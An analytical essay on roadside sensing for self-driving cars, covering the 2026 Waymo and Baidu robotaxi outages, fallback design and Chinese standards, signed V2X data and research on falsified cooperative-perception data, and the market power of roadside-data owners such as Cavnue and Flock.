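SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts the company's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000, so the higher number may include repeat stalls by the same cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually paused the service,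 directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The power grid failed, which put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's remote workers then could not keep up. The blackout is good evidence that a shared resource can cope with normal demand and still fail when many cars need it at the same moment. Waymo's cars drive without roadside sensors, so the blackout does not show how often such sensors would break down, although any in the affected area without backup power would have gone off too. The 7,000 crossings also favour onboard perception, because a car that needed a message from the signal controller could not have made any of them unless the controller and its radio had backup power.

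City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and agreed that it relied too much on police and firefighters to move its cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said those workers were becoming "default roadside assistance". City officials complained that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond. Waymo described changes to its software, dispatcher training and handling of urgent requests. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have more.

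After Waymo's San Francisco outage, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules that require backup remote operations, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University warned that an earthquake would be a harder test. Both told Insurance Journal that companies should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Fleet size matters because the harm from a shared failure grows with the number of cars that depend on the same system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was looking into the outage and drafting standards for remote drivers. There was still no federal safety law for automated vehicles in May 2026, according to Gioino.

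### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). No injuries were reported, although other vehicles ran into some of the stationary cars.

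Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. The app still showed his trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered. After about 30 minutes, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours.

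Lu also said that the car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. If he was right, the car could still steer and probably still perceive the road, and it may have been waiting for an instruction.

Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have published a detailed cause, although a city transport official promised in April that the findings would be made public. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's servers than had a fault in their driving software. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without giving a source, that the cars lost their connection and that this triggered a fallback in which they stopped where they were. The recorded message is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

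Nothing in these accounts suggests that roadside sensors were involved, and Baidu's current robotaxi has 38 sensors of its own. If the connection did fail, the Wuhan outage is evidence that a car with full onboard perception can still depend on a shared service because its software makes it stop without one. But the outage doesn't show that losing roadside data would stop a car, since designers can choose a different response to that loss.

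The outage also shows a weakness in availability targets. A service that failed like this for two hours once a year would still be available 99.98 per cent of the time, which is better than either source in the earlier calculation. Yet this outage interrupted Baidu's service in the city for four months.

The failure also hurt other companies. In April, China stopped issuing new licences, which prevented all robotaxi companies from adding cars, starting new pilots or entering more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. A safety review of the whole industry ended in late June. By 24 July, China had gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports, and one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

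Wuhan's recovery was slower. In August people could again order cars in three outlying districts, although users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). That month Apollo Go updated its terms of service, which list network faults, lost communications and power failures among the risks passengers accept when they book. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reports that around mid-November local authorities said Apollo Go was testing on roads in one development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

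### Keeping a failure small

Having fewer cars share the same equipment is one way to limit a shared failure. In the Waterloo trial, the poles sent their object lists to a central server, so a server fault could have cut off data from every junction it served. A computer at each junction could instead merge the lists and broadcast them directly to cars by radio. Cars would then still get data if the city's platform or the mobile network went down.

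Local equipment does not necessarily fail less often. If each junction works 99.9 per cent of the time, a car that crosses 20 of them has about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one out of order. But the car loses help only at that junction, and cars elsewhere in the city are unaffected. However, few cars have the direct radio this requires. A city could use both, and keep the server for data that cars can store in advance, such as closures.

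Separate computers can still fail together if they all run the same software. If an operator updates every junction on the same night, one faulty update could disable them all, which is the kind of failure that separate computers were meant to prevent. Updating a few junctions first and watching them for some days costs little and would catch many such errors.

Backup power would protect roadside equipment against a power cut, the common cause of the failures in San Francisco. Roadside sensors and a computer that together draw 500 watts would need a 2-kilowatt-hour battery to run for four hours. The same battery would run a 20-watt radio alone for 100 hours, so declared data, which needs only the radio, is much easier to keep available than observed data. Cars that receive data over the mobile network will still lose it unless that network also has backup power.

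A backup battery that powers the radio but not the signal lamps can create a new danger. In a power cut, the lamps go dark, but the controller may still run through its cycle and broadcast green to an approaching car. Drivers on the crossing road see a dark signal, stop, and then take their turn, while the car that received the message drives through at full speed. The controller must therefore check whether the lamps have power and, if they don't, report the signal as dark.

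### Messages that reveal a fault

A roadside unit that keeps sending old data is more dangerous than one that stops sending. If its computer hangs while its radio repeats the last object list, each message arrives on time and looks normal, but the list may show an empty crossing that a pedestrian has since entered. To catch this, each message has to include the time of measurement as well as the time of sending, and the car has to discard measurements too old for its purpose.

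The car also needs to distinguish "nobody is there" from "the sensor is off". A roadside unit can help by sending its list of detected road users ten times a second, even when the list is empty. If several lists in a row fail to arrive, the car treats the source as lost.

Sending a confidence value with the data helps with gradual faults. When fog or ice shortens a lidar's range, the roadside unit can lower this value and report the smaller area it still covers, and a car programmed to be cautious will slow down. This works only for faults that the unit can detect. A misaligned lidar will report wrong positions with full confidence, so the car still has to compare them with its own detections. Deliberately false data is harder to detect than misalignment.

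### A fallback that clears the lane

What the car should do after a loss depends on what it has left.

| What the car loses | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Message with the signal's colour | Read the lamps, or treat a dark signal as a four-way stop |
| Roadside view past an obstruction | Slow down to suit its own view |
| Link to remote workers | Drive on, and park safely if it meets something it cannot resolve |
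| Some of its own sensors | Leave the lane slowly using those that still work |

In the first three cases, a car with working onboard sensors does not need to stop in the lane, but in the second it needs enough distance to slow down. In the parked-van example, a car can safely pass at 50 km/h with help from a roadside camera, but only at 25 km/h without it. Slowing from 50 to 25 km/h takes about 19 metres, including half a second to react. If the data stops when the car is 10 metres from the van, the car will still be travelling at about 45 km/h when it reaches the van.

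A planner can avoid this by keeping to 50 km/h only while it could still slow down in time if the next message never came. Within the last 19 metres it can't, so it would have to slow down before then or rely briefly on the camera. The risk from random faults in a single unit is tiny, since the data would have to fail in the second or so while someone was stepping out. But a faulty server could put many cars in this position in the same second.

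Moving out of the lane takes more perception than stopping in it, because the car has to find a gap in the traffic and a place to park. China will require cars to attempt this under GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told Xinhua that a Level 4 car's fallback must aim to stop the car in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. For Level 3, the fallback must aim to stop the car at the side of the road, also clear of traffic. A driverless car that got all its perception from roadside sensors could not meet the Level 4 aim if it lost its connection in a middle lane.

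In San Francisco, Waymo could tell its cars to park because its connection to them still worked. Cars that had lost their connection would not have received that instruction. A car that loses its connection therefore has to start its fallback itself, without waiting for permission from a remote worker or a server.

### Rules against depending on a connection

The approval draft of the Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, allowed remote assistance but specified that an automated system should not depend on it for the driving task, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. If communication became unstable or the remote help failed, the car had to handle the situation with its own systems, for example by making a safe stop. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) likewise describes an earlier proposal as limiting the role of remote human assistance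 at Level 4. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, though its wording may differ from the draft.

Such a rule would still let a car use a roadside camera to detect a pedestrian sooner, or a closure feed to choose another route, as long as it could drive or stop safely without them. The rule would exclude a car that needs the connection for its fallback. It would also exclude some useful vehicles, such as a slow shuttle with no sensors of its own on a fully equipped private route, unless regulators made an exception for places where stopping is harmless.

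Not all Chinese rules reduce the role of remote control. Chongqing's law on connected vehicles, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly provides for a safety officer to take over a car through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. A remote takeover is useful when a single car gets stuck but not when the cloud platform fails, so the car needs another response ready for that failure.

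Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026, also cover the aftermath. According to the same guide, an immobilised driverless car must go into a fallback that minimises risk, and the operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each car must have its own remote safety officer, unless the operator has approval to use one for every three cars. These numbers suit isolated breakdowns. With 100 cars stuck at once, as in Wuhan, an operator with one officer for every three cars would have about 33 remote officers and would need up to 100 people ready to travel, unless one person could deal with several cars nearby.

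## Can false roadside data mislead a car?

A car can notice when roadside data stops and start its fallback, but false data that arrives on time and in the right format gives it no reason to. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026), a traffic simulation, describes two fallbacks for a car that relies on the radio message to decide whether to stop at a signal. The car can come to a controlled stop, or switch to ordinary cruise control and keep moving.

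Some roadside data is false by accident. A misaligned lidar shifts every object it reports, and an outdated lane map is wrong about the same lane all day. An attacker can choose to falsify the one object that matters, so the random noise in the 2026 audit by Zhao and colleagues is a poor guide to the danger. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most accidental detection errors in simulated traffic were brief and more than 50 metres from the car. An attacker would usually need to falsify something close by, for long enough to affect the car's tracking. In the same study, removing an oncoming vehicle from the car's list of obstacles throughout a simulated left turn led to a collision.

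False data can be worse than no data because it can make a car drive less cautiously. In the parked-van example, a cautious car without roadside data passes at 25 km/h and can stop if a pedestrian steps out. If a false message reports that nobody is there and the car stays at 50 km/h, it hits her at about 35 km/h. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated platoon. False data placed the vehicles ahead 80 metres farther away than they were, and a car that received this data sped up and hit the one in front.

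### What a signature proves

Digital signatures stop strangers from sending such messages. ISO/TC 204's *ITS Cybersecurity Controls* sets out the chain of certificates behind them, which works roughly as follows:

1. A root authority, whose certificate is already in the car, certifies other authorities.
2. One of these authorities gives a new roadside unit a long-term credential that identifies it as a legitimate device.
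3. The unit uses the credential to obtain short-lived certificates for signing messages. Each certificate lists the kinds of message the unit may send.
4. The unit computes a signature from the message and a secret key.
5. The car checks the signature with the matching public key, follows the certificates back to a root it trusts, and confirms that the unit may send this kind of message.

The signature check fails if even one digit of a message changes on the way, so a valid signature shows that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid signature does not show that the content is true. For example, a miscalibrated camera can send an inaccurate report with a valid signature.

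The system also works only if cars and roadside units trust the same certificate authorities. Several companies issue certificates in the United States, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) warns that North America has no commonly accepted certificate policy, so devices with certificates from different companies may reject each other's messages.

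The European Commission publishes a common list of trusted authorities, but cars in Europe can still fail to display a genuine warning. Austria's motorway operator signs its messages under a Volkswagen system, because in 2019 Volkswagen was the only carmaker with the technology in cars on the road. An expert from the operator told Wille, Skytterholm and Meland (*Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, 2025) that if it switched to the European system alone, its messages would be secure but cars would not display them.

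### When an authorised unit is compromised

An intruder who controls a roadside unit can have it sign false messages, which will pass every car's signature check. The intruder could instead tamper with a system that feeds the unit, such as the signal controller, and the uncompromised unit would then sign and broadcast the controller's false output.

*A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) examined the software of three controllers, two of which had run in field trials, in Helsinki and Orlando. It reported 17 flaws, whose effects included green lights for conflicting movements, too little time for vehicles to clear the junction, and a pedestrian phase cut from 10 seconds to 5. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 7 metres in 5 seconds, only halfway across a four-lane road.

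In the tested set-ups, anyone with network access could trigger four of the flaws without logging in. Seven others arose without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a fault. Gao and Liu ran the software on test computers, without the separate safety monitor that signal cabinets use to catch conflicting green lights. They therefore did not show that conflicting greens would appear on a street. Such a monitor may not catch a crossing time that is too short.

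Researchers have taken control of a deployed traffic signal system through its network, and others have worsened congestion in tests by sending signals false reports from connected cars. A car that compares its camera image with the radio message would not detect a manipulated signal controller, because the lamps and the message would agree. Human drivers would see the same false green light, so they face this danger too.

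### Invented, erased and displaced objects

Researchers have mostly studied false objects in data that cars share with one another. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) added fake objects or erased real ones with over 86 per cent success in simulation. Their defence caught 91.5 per cent of the attempts and raised false alarms 3 per cent of the time. More recent studies have found false data that is harder to detect.

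Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, instead slightly shifted the positions of real objects in the data. In single snapshots, 75 to 94 per cent of attempts displaced the object roughly as intended. Over several frames, small shifts could make a car in the next lane appear to be cutting in. In closed-loop simulations, where the deceived car's reactions changed the traffic around it, this caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. Hiding an approaching car raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 cases.

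In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) falsified shared data only where the receiving car could not check it. On one simulated dataset, this cut average precision from about 90 to 61. The attack worked without access to the car's software, so keeping a detector's design secret offers little protection.

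The table shows how often defences in the 2026 studies caught the sender of the false data. Liu and colleagues' figures are for a single false object in a shared object list.

| Study | What was false | Earlier defences | The study's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Positions of real objects, over several frames | At most 13% | 58–84% in simulation, about 50% on real recordings |
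| Lin and colleagues | Areas the car could not check | Almost none | Over 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | One erased object | 97% | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | One invented object | 11% | 100% |

The earlier method caught 97 per cent of erasures but also wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of honest partners. It missed most inventions partly because it gave each sender a single trust score. A sender that reports 50 objects correctly and one falsely is still right 98 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues keep a separate score for each suspicious object and judge the sender by the lowest score.

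Their method still wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of honest partners before any attack on a real object had begun. At that rate, a car that passed 20 honest roadside units on each trip would wrongly flag at least one on about a quarter of trips. The method can also miss false data that lasts only a frame or two.

In all these studies, the false data came from a participant that the system accepted as legitimate, usually a car. The system would also accept a compromised roadside unit as legitimate, and the unit might do more damage if cars gave its data more weight.

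### Checks on the content

A signature cannot establish that a message is true, so the car also has to check the content. The most direct way is to compare the message with what the car's own sensors detect. If the roadside unit reports a pedestrian on a stretch of crossing that the car's lidar shows is empty, the car can discard the report. This works well for large errors within the sensors' view, but a half-metre shift in an object's reported position can pass as ordinary misalignment.

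A simpler check is whether the data are physically plausible. *Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Overview*, a guide for connected junctions, gives the examples of a vehicle that reports a position hundreds of miles away or a speed of 150 mph (240 km/h). Comparing successive messages can also reveal false data, since a real pedestrian does not appear from nowhere or jump three metres between messages. However, carefully falsified data can obey the laws of motion and pass these checks.

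The car can also check whether its sources agree. Two cameras on different poles are a useful check on each other, unless one server merges their reports and an intruder controls that server. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also exploit these checks by using physical objects on the road to make honest cars disagree, so that the defence wrongly excludes one of them. Ignoring the disputed areas when scoring trust cut the success of this attack by 35 to 100 per cent.

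A car can pass on the effects of a false message while sending only true ones. In a simulation by Gaber and colleagues, one vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement. That broadcast influenced a second vehicle, which had no false message to reject. A car that brakes for a falsely reported pedestrian could affect the traffic behind it in the same way.

If a device keeps sending impossible data, other devices can report it, and the authority can revoke its certificates so that cars stop accepting its messages. USDOT's training course *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* lists deciding whom to believe among the major challenges of running the system. Revocation also takes time, because someone has to notice the problem and the news has to reach the cars. Revocation therefore limits how long a compromised unit can do harm but does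 not prevent the first false message.

### A pedestrian the car cannot see

Suppose a roadside unit reports a pedestrian behind a parked van. The message has a valid signature, the reported walking speed is normal, and no other sensor covers the spot. The car cannot check the report with its own sensors because the van blocks their view, which is also why the report is useful. Lin and colleagues call this "verification asymmetry", meaning that the most valuable shared information is also the hardest to verify.

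Zhang and colleagues doubt that false data about a car's blind spots matters much, because the affected objects tend to be far away. In one typical case, the nearest was more than 20 metres from the car. Their argument is reasonable for traffic several lanes away, but a parked van can hide someone within two metres of the car's path.

The car therefore has to act without knowing whether the report is true. Let p be the probability that it is true, M the expected harm from ignoring a real pedestrian, and F the expected harm from braking for a false one. Braking is the better choice when

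pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M)

Suppose that ignoring a real pedestrian causes a crash half the time, that one in 100 needless emergency stops causes a rear-end crash, and that the two kinds of crash do equal harm. The car should then brake if a roadside report of a pedestrian has more than a 2 per cent chance of being true. Hitting a pedestrian usually does more harm than a rear-end crash, which lowers the threshold.

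This favours braking even for a fairly unreliable source, but it treats each report in isolation. An intruder can send the same false report to every passing car that can receive it. If 20,000 vehicles a day use the junction and 4 per cent can receive the data, 800 get the false report. If each made an emergency stop, there would be eight rear-end crashes a day under the same assumption.

A gentler response causes much less delay. Slowing from 50 to 25 km/h at 2 m/s², passing the van and speeding up again takes about 2.5 seconds longer than driving past at 50 km/h. For all 800 cars, that adds up to about 33 minutes a day. The car needs about 36 metres to slow down this gently, so it needs an early warning, which a camera with a clear view can often provide. At 25 km/h, the car can still stop if the pedestrian turns out to be real.

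The car may be able to check the report a few seconds later, when it passes the van and its own sensors cover the spot. Finding the spot empty once proves little, because the pedestrian may have walked away, but a unit is less reliable if the pedestrians it reports are never there. This check works better against repeated false alarms than against a single false report from a unit that has been accurate for months. False alarms also do lasting harm if developers respond by ignoring the unit, because cars could then miss a real warning.

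A false report that nobody is behind the van is more dangerous than a false report that someone is there, but it is easier to defend against. The car can follow a rule that roadside data may slow it down but never let it drive faster than its own view allows. A false report that the road is clear is then no more dangerous than no report at all. The drawback is that the car gives up the time it could have saved by trusting an accurate report.

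### Onboard sensors can be deceived too

A car that refuses outside data can still be deceived. *SoK* (2025) reviews a range of attacks on self-driving cars' own sensors, and *PHANTOM* (2025) studies physical objects designed to mislead a car's perception. False roadside data and attacks on onboard perception differ more in how many cars they can reach than in whether they can mislead a car.

| What someone falsifies | Cars it can reach |
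|---|---|
| An object or marking on the street | Cars with vulnerable software that pass the spot |
| One roadside unit | Every equipped car that passes the junction |
| A server that merges data for a city | Every car in the city that uses the service |
| The key of a certificate authority | Every car that trusts that authority |
| A carmaker's software update | Every car that installs it |

Deceiving a car's sensors usually requires something physical near the car and may work only in certain conditions. For example, one attack in the *SoK* review succeeds more often in low light and on highly reflective surfaces. But someone in another country could send a false message through a city server to thousands of cars at once, in any light. The last row also applies to self-contained cars, so a carmaker has to protect its update system whether or not its cars use roadside data.

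Roadside data can also help expose an attempt to deceive the car. *PHANTOM* proposes comparing the views of several vehicles as a defence, and a roadside camera could add another angle. To deceive a car that compares its own view with the roadside data, an attacker would have to falsify both consistently. Behind the parked van, where the car cannot see, the attacker would only have to falsify the roadside data.

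## Who would own the roadside data, and what power would that give?

The owner of a roadside network decides what data each car receives, what the data costs and how long to keep recordings of the street. This lets the owner influence cars without having to break into the network, as an attacker would. Whether anyone can limit that power depends partly on whether a fleet or city that dislikes the terms can switch to another supplier.

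### Why a junction has room for only one owner

Roadside sensing resembles a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, because almost all its costs are fixed. On the earlier assumptions, a junction with sensors costs about $20,000 a year, half for construction spread over ten years and half for upkeep, whether ten cars or 20,000 receive its broadcast. A competitor would have to install a second set of sensors at the same junction and spend another $20,000 a year to detect the same pedestrians.

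The table shows what an owner would have to charge each equipped car per pass to cover its costs, at a junction used by 20,000 vehicles a day.

| Penetration | One owner | Two owners with half the equipped cars each |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.8 cents | 13.7 cents |
| 25% | 1.1 cents | 2.2 cents |
| 100% | 0.3 cents | 0.5 cents |

The most an owner can charge depends on what the car loses without the data. In the parked-van example, a car without a roadside view takes about 2.5 seconds longer to pass. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that delay costs 1.4 cents. This estimate ignores any crash the data prevents, and also the many passes on which nothing blocks the view. At that price, no owner would cover its costs if only 4 per cent of cars were equipped to use the data. At 25 per cent, there would be enough revenue for one owner but not for two. If every car were equipped, two owners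 could cover their costs, but each would rather cut its price than lose a large fleet that costs almost nothing to serve. The price would fall towards zero, and an investor who foresaw this would not build the second set of sensors.

Letting a different company own each junction could make the data more expensive than letting one company own them all. The French economist Augustin Cournot showed in 1838 that separate monopolists who each sell one part of a product charge more in total than a single monopolist would. Suppose every fleet buys the data for a route if it is free, none buys at a price of 1, and demand falls steadily in between. A single owner earns most by charging ½, and half the fleets buy. If n owners each control one junction on the route, the total price becomes n/(n + 1). With 20 owners that is 0.95, so only about 5 per cent of fleets buy, and the owners together earn less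 than the single owner would. The full effect applies only to cars that need data from every junction on the route. A car that can do without the data from an expensive junction by slowing down there avoids most of it.

Companies can also compete before anyone builds the equipment. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a government can let firms bid to be the only supplier and choose the one that offers users the lowest price. The economist Oliver Williamson objected in 1976 that this works badly for long contracts when technology is changing, because nobody can specify the terms in advance and the first winner has an advantage at renewal. His objection applies well to roadside equipment, because radio standards change within the life of the hardware and nobody knows how many paying users there will be.

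### What an owner could do

The data's owner has a stronger monopoly when cars depend on the data. If a car can manage without it by slowing down, the owner can charge about 1.4 cents in the van example. If the car cannot drive without it, the owner can charge up to whatever the trip earns after other costs. A fleet that earns $5 on that basis from a trip across 20 junctions could pay up to 25 cents at each, about 18 times as much.

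The owner could refuse to serve a fleet, or serve every fleet but favour one. For instance, it could send data to a rival of that fleet a fraction of a second late, so that moving road users appeared in the wrong place. The rival would notice only that the service worked slightly less well for its cars, and would struggle to prove why.

Favouritism of this kind is harder over direct radio, because a broadcast reaches every equipped car at once and a car can receive it without revealing its identity. Unless the owner encrypts the messages, it cannot easily charge for them or withhold them. A server on the mobile network can require an account, serve some customers faster than others and log where each car was when it requested data. The mobile network is easier for carmakers to adopt, but it gives the owner more control.

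An owner that also sends commands or controls traffic signals could direct traffic for its own benefit, for example by giving one fleet longer green lights or by slowing the free lanes beside a toll lane. Its sensors also record everyone in view, and although drivers can decline to install a V2X radio, pedestrians cannot opt out of being recorded by roadside lidar.

### A private lane in Michigan

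The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 179* (2022), a law for a privately run automated road, allows the state transport department to reserve a lane for certain vehicles and let a private provider set and collect fees for it. The act overrides conflicting local ordinances. It sets no limit on the fee and does not require the provider to treat fleets equally.

The plan behind the law covers about 39 miles of Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. The state transport department (MDOT) says in *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project* that Cavnue, which builds roads with sensors, won the work through a competitive tender in 2020. The project would convert the existing left lane. Any vehicle could use the lane at first, but the department might reserve it for connected and automated vehicles once enough of them were using it. Cavnue has paid for the design work, and the department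 expects private money to fund construction.

Under the kind of competition Demsetz proposed, bidders would have had to commit to a price for users. Michigan instead chose its partner first and still has not decided whether, when or how to charge. The state must therefore negotiate any fee with a company that no longer faces rivals.

On 21 May 2025 the board of Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, voted unanimously to oppose the corridor and any toll lanes in the county, according to Transport Topics' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor*. The board worried about fair access and the effect of tolls on low-income people. Yousef Rabhi, a county commissioner, had complained to the radio station WEMU (2024) that the company would profit from a road "that we the people own".

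The state can reasonably reply that fees would go towards building, running and maintaining the lane, that buses would use it free, and that taxpayers would avoid the risk that few suitable cars appear. The company's power is also limited for now. Charging on an interstate needs federal approval, and in *Automated Vehicle Roadway Systems* (2022), a non-partisan analysis for state legislators, the House Fiscal Agency doubts that the act gives the department enough authority to charge at all. So far Cavnue has run only a three-mile pilot, which MDOT expected to end in December 2025.

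Cavnue's investors gave rival fleets a further reason for concern. Axios' *First look* (2024) described the company as a subsidiary of Alphabet's Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, and Alphabet also owns Waymo. Ford and Sidewalk together provided $130 million, according to the Ann Arbor magazine Current. There is no sign that Cavnue favoured Alphabet's or Ford's vehicles, but a competitor planning to depend on the lane would have wanted a guarantee of equal treatment.

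In February 2026 the engineering firm Consor, backed by the investment company New Mountain Capital, bought Cavnue (PrivSource's *Consor Engineers Acquires Cavnue to Integrate Smart Road Delivery* (2026) gives the date). The sale made the road's operator somewhat more independent of the fleets, but it created a different conflict of interest, because Consor advises state transport departments and can now recommend its own product to them.

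### Public roads with a single supplier

Cavnue has a smaller role in Texas. The state's transport department, TxDOT, operates just over four miles of State Highway 130 near Austin as a smart corridor, with Cavnue as its partner. The cameras and software send hazard alerts to the state's own traffic centre. Nobody pays Cavnue a toll for the data, and if the contract gives Texas the rights to it, the state could publish it for every fleet without rewriting a concession.

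A state can own the road and still depend on its supplier. Cavnue also has a freight corridor planned on the road to Georgia's main container port, according to Axios' *The road to smarter highways* (2025). TDOT's *The Tennessee Department of Transportation Names Firm to Lead Smart Freight Corridor* (2026) announced another in March, on Interstate 40 outside Memphis. In April Virginia's traffic centre arranged to use the company's data services, according to TollRoadsNews. Cavnue now has projects or agreements in five states, including Michigan and Texas. Having one main supplier can help, because a lorry maker would rather connect to one system than to five. But a state that wanted to change supplier might have to replace software, retrain staff and lose compatibility with its neighbours.

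The same tension exists in the market for the chips inside the radios. Qualcomm, the American chipmaker, announced in May 2023 that it would buy Autotalks, an Israeli V2X chip specialist. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union looked into the deal, and the companies abandoned it in March 2024. The FTC, the US competition regulator, said its staff had worried about harm to competition in V2X chips and called the outcome "a win for car buyers". On 5 June 2025, Qualcomm announced that it had completed the purchase after all (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Qualcomm completes Autotalks acquisition a year after global antitrust scrutiny*). The Israeli news site CTech puts the likely price at $350 million to $400 million.

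In GSMA's *Qualcomm Acquires Autotalks to Boost V2X Deployments*, Qualcomm argues that carmakers can now get a full range of tested products for cars, motorcycles and roadside units from one company. In *Time is a healer for Qualcomm’s acquisition of Autotalks*, Flaherty weighs the hope that the deal will speed adoption against the risk that it will reduce choice. Both effects are plausible. A chipmaker cannot see or withhold a city's data, so it has much narrower power than a road operator. But it can raise the price of the radios, which few carmakers install even now.

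### China's city platforms

In China, local governments and companies close to them have mostly kept control of the data. When the industry ministry named its 20 pilot cities in July 2024, it said they would try a business model that shared the gains among state-owned platforms, carmakers, operators and technology companies, according to the news service Yicai.

In Beijing, one company builds and runs the demonstration zone under the guidance of the zone's officials. A document from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology lists the same company first among the organisations that drafted the city's voluntary standard for operating and maintaining roadside equipment. The list also includes Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. It makes sense to consult companies that know how the equipment fails, but they have an obvious interest in requirements that their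 own products already meet. This will matter more if Beijing carries out its five-year plan for the digital economy, which would extend the area covered by smart-city and connected-car services from 600 square kilometres in 2025 to 2,260 by 2030, which is everything inside the Sixth Ring Road.

Shenzhen's government supervises connected vehicles using a platform that collects data on them from across the city, according to SUTPC, the planning institute that built the platform. A regulator with its own records doesn't have to ask a company for them, whereas San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for operating details and Waymo refused. But if roadside data played a part in a crash, the city would be investigating a system it runs itself.

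These monopolies are local. The Nanjing Municipal Government centres its plan on a single city platform, and other cities have built their own. Caixin's *‘Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration’ Pilot Program to Include 20 Cities* (2024) reported that the ministry wanted a unified framework of standards by 2026. But Internet Info Agency reported that speakers at an industry forum in April 2026 still named standards and data coordination among the bottlenecks. A carmaker that sells across China may therefore have to deal with many owners, each the only one in its city.

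### What happened to Flock's cameras

A city can own or rent roadside equipment and still lose track of who uses the data. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read their number plates and store the time and place in a database that police can search. Petrovich (2026) reports in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* that Pflugerville, a city near Austin, cancelled its $87,500 contract in August 2026 after a resident found that 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches. Police can search many cities' cameras in one query, so most of those searches probably had little to do with Pflugerville. But the city had paid for the cameras to help its own police, and hundreds of other agencies were using them.

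The main fear elsewhere has been that federal immigration officials use the data. By July, the American Civil Liberties Union had counted more than 55 localities that left Flock within a year (Curl, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, 2026). By the end of August, another campaign group, Secure Justice, had counted 214 cities and counties that had left since 2021, 90 of them in August alone (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Both groups oppose the cameras, and neither figure shows how many places kept them or signed up. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) on the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

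Aleksey (2026) reports in *Flock is out* that the city council of Albany, California, considered replacing Flock with Motorola and using fewer cameras, but rejected that contract too.

Police value Flock's product because it identifies vehicles. A roadside sensor can warn cars about a hidden cyclist without identifying the cyclist. But both kinds of network put cameras on poles, send the results to shared software and can add new users through a change of settings. Texas's smart corridor begins at Pflugerville Parkway, so some drivers who no longer pass Flock's cameras now pass the state's cameras.

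A roadside driving network might also be harder for critics to shut down than Flock's plate readers, which a city can turn off without disrupting transport. If thousands of taxis, buses and lorries needed the roadside sensors to drive, a council that objected to how someone used the data would have to choose between protecting privacy and keeping those vehicles running.

### The power of self-contained fleets

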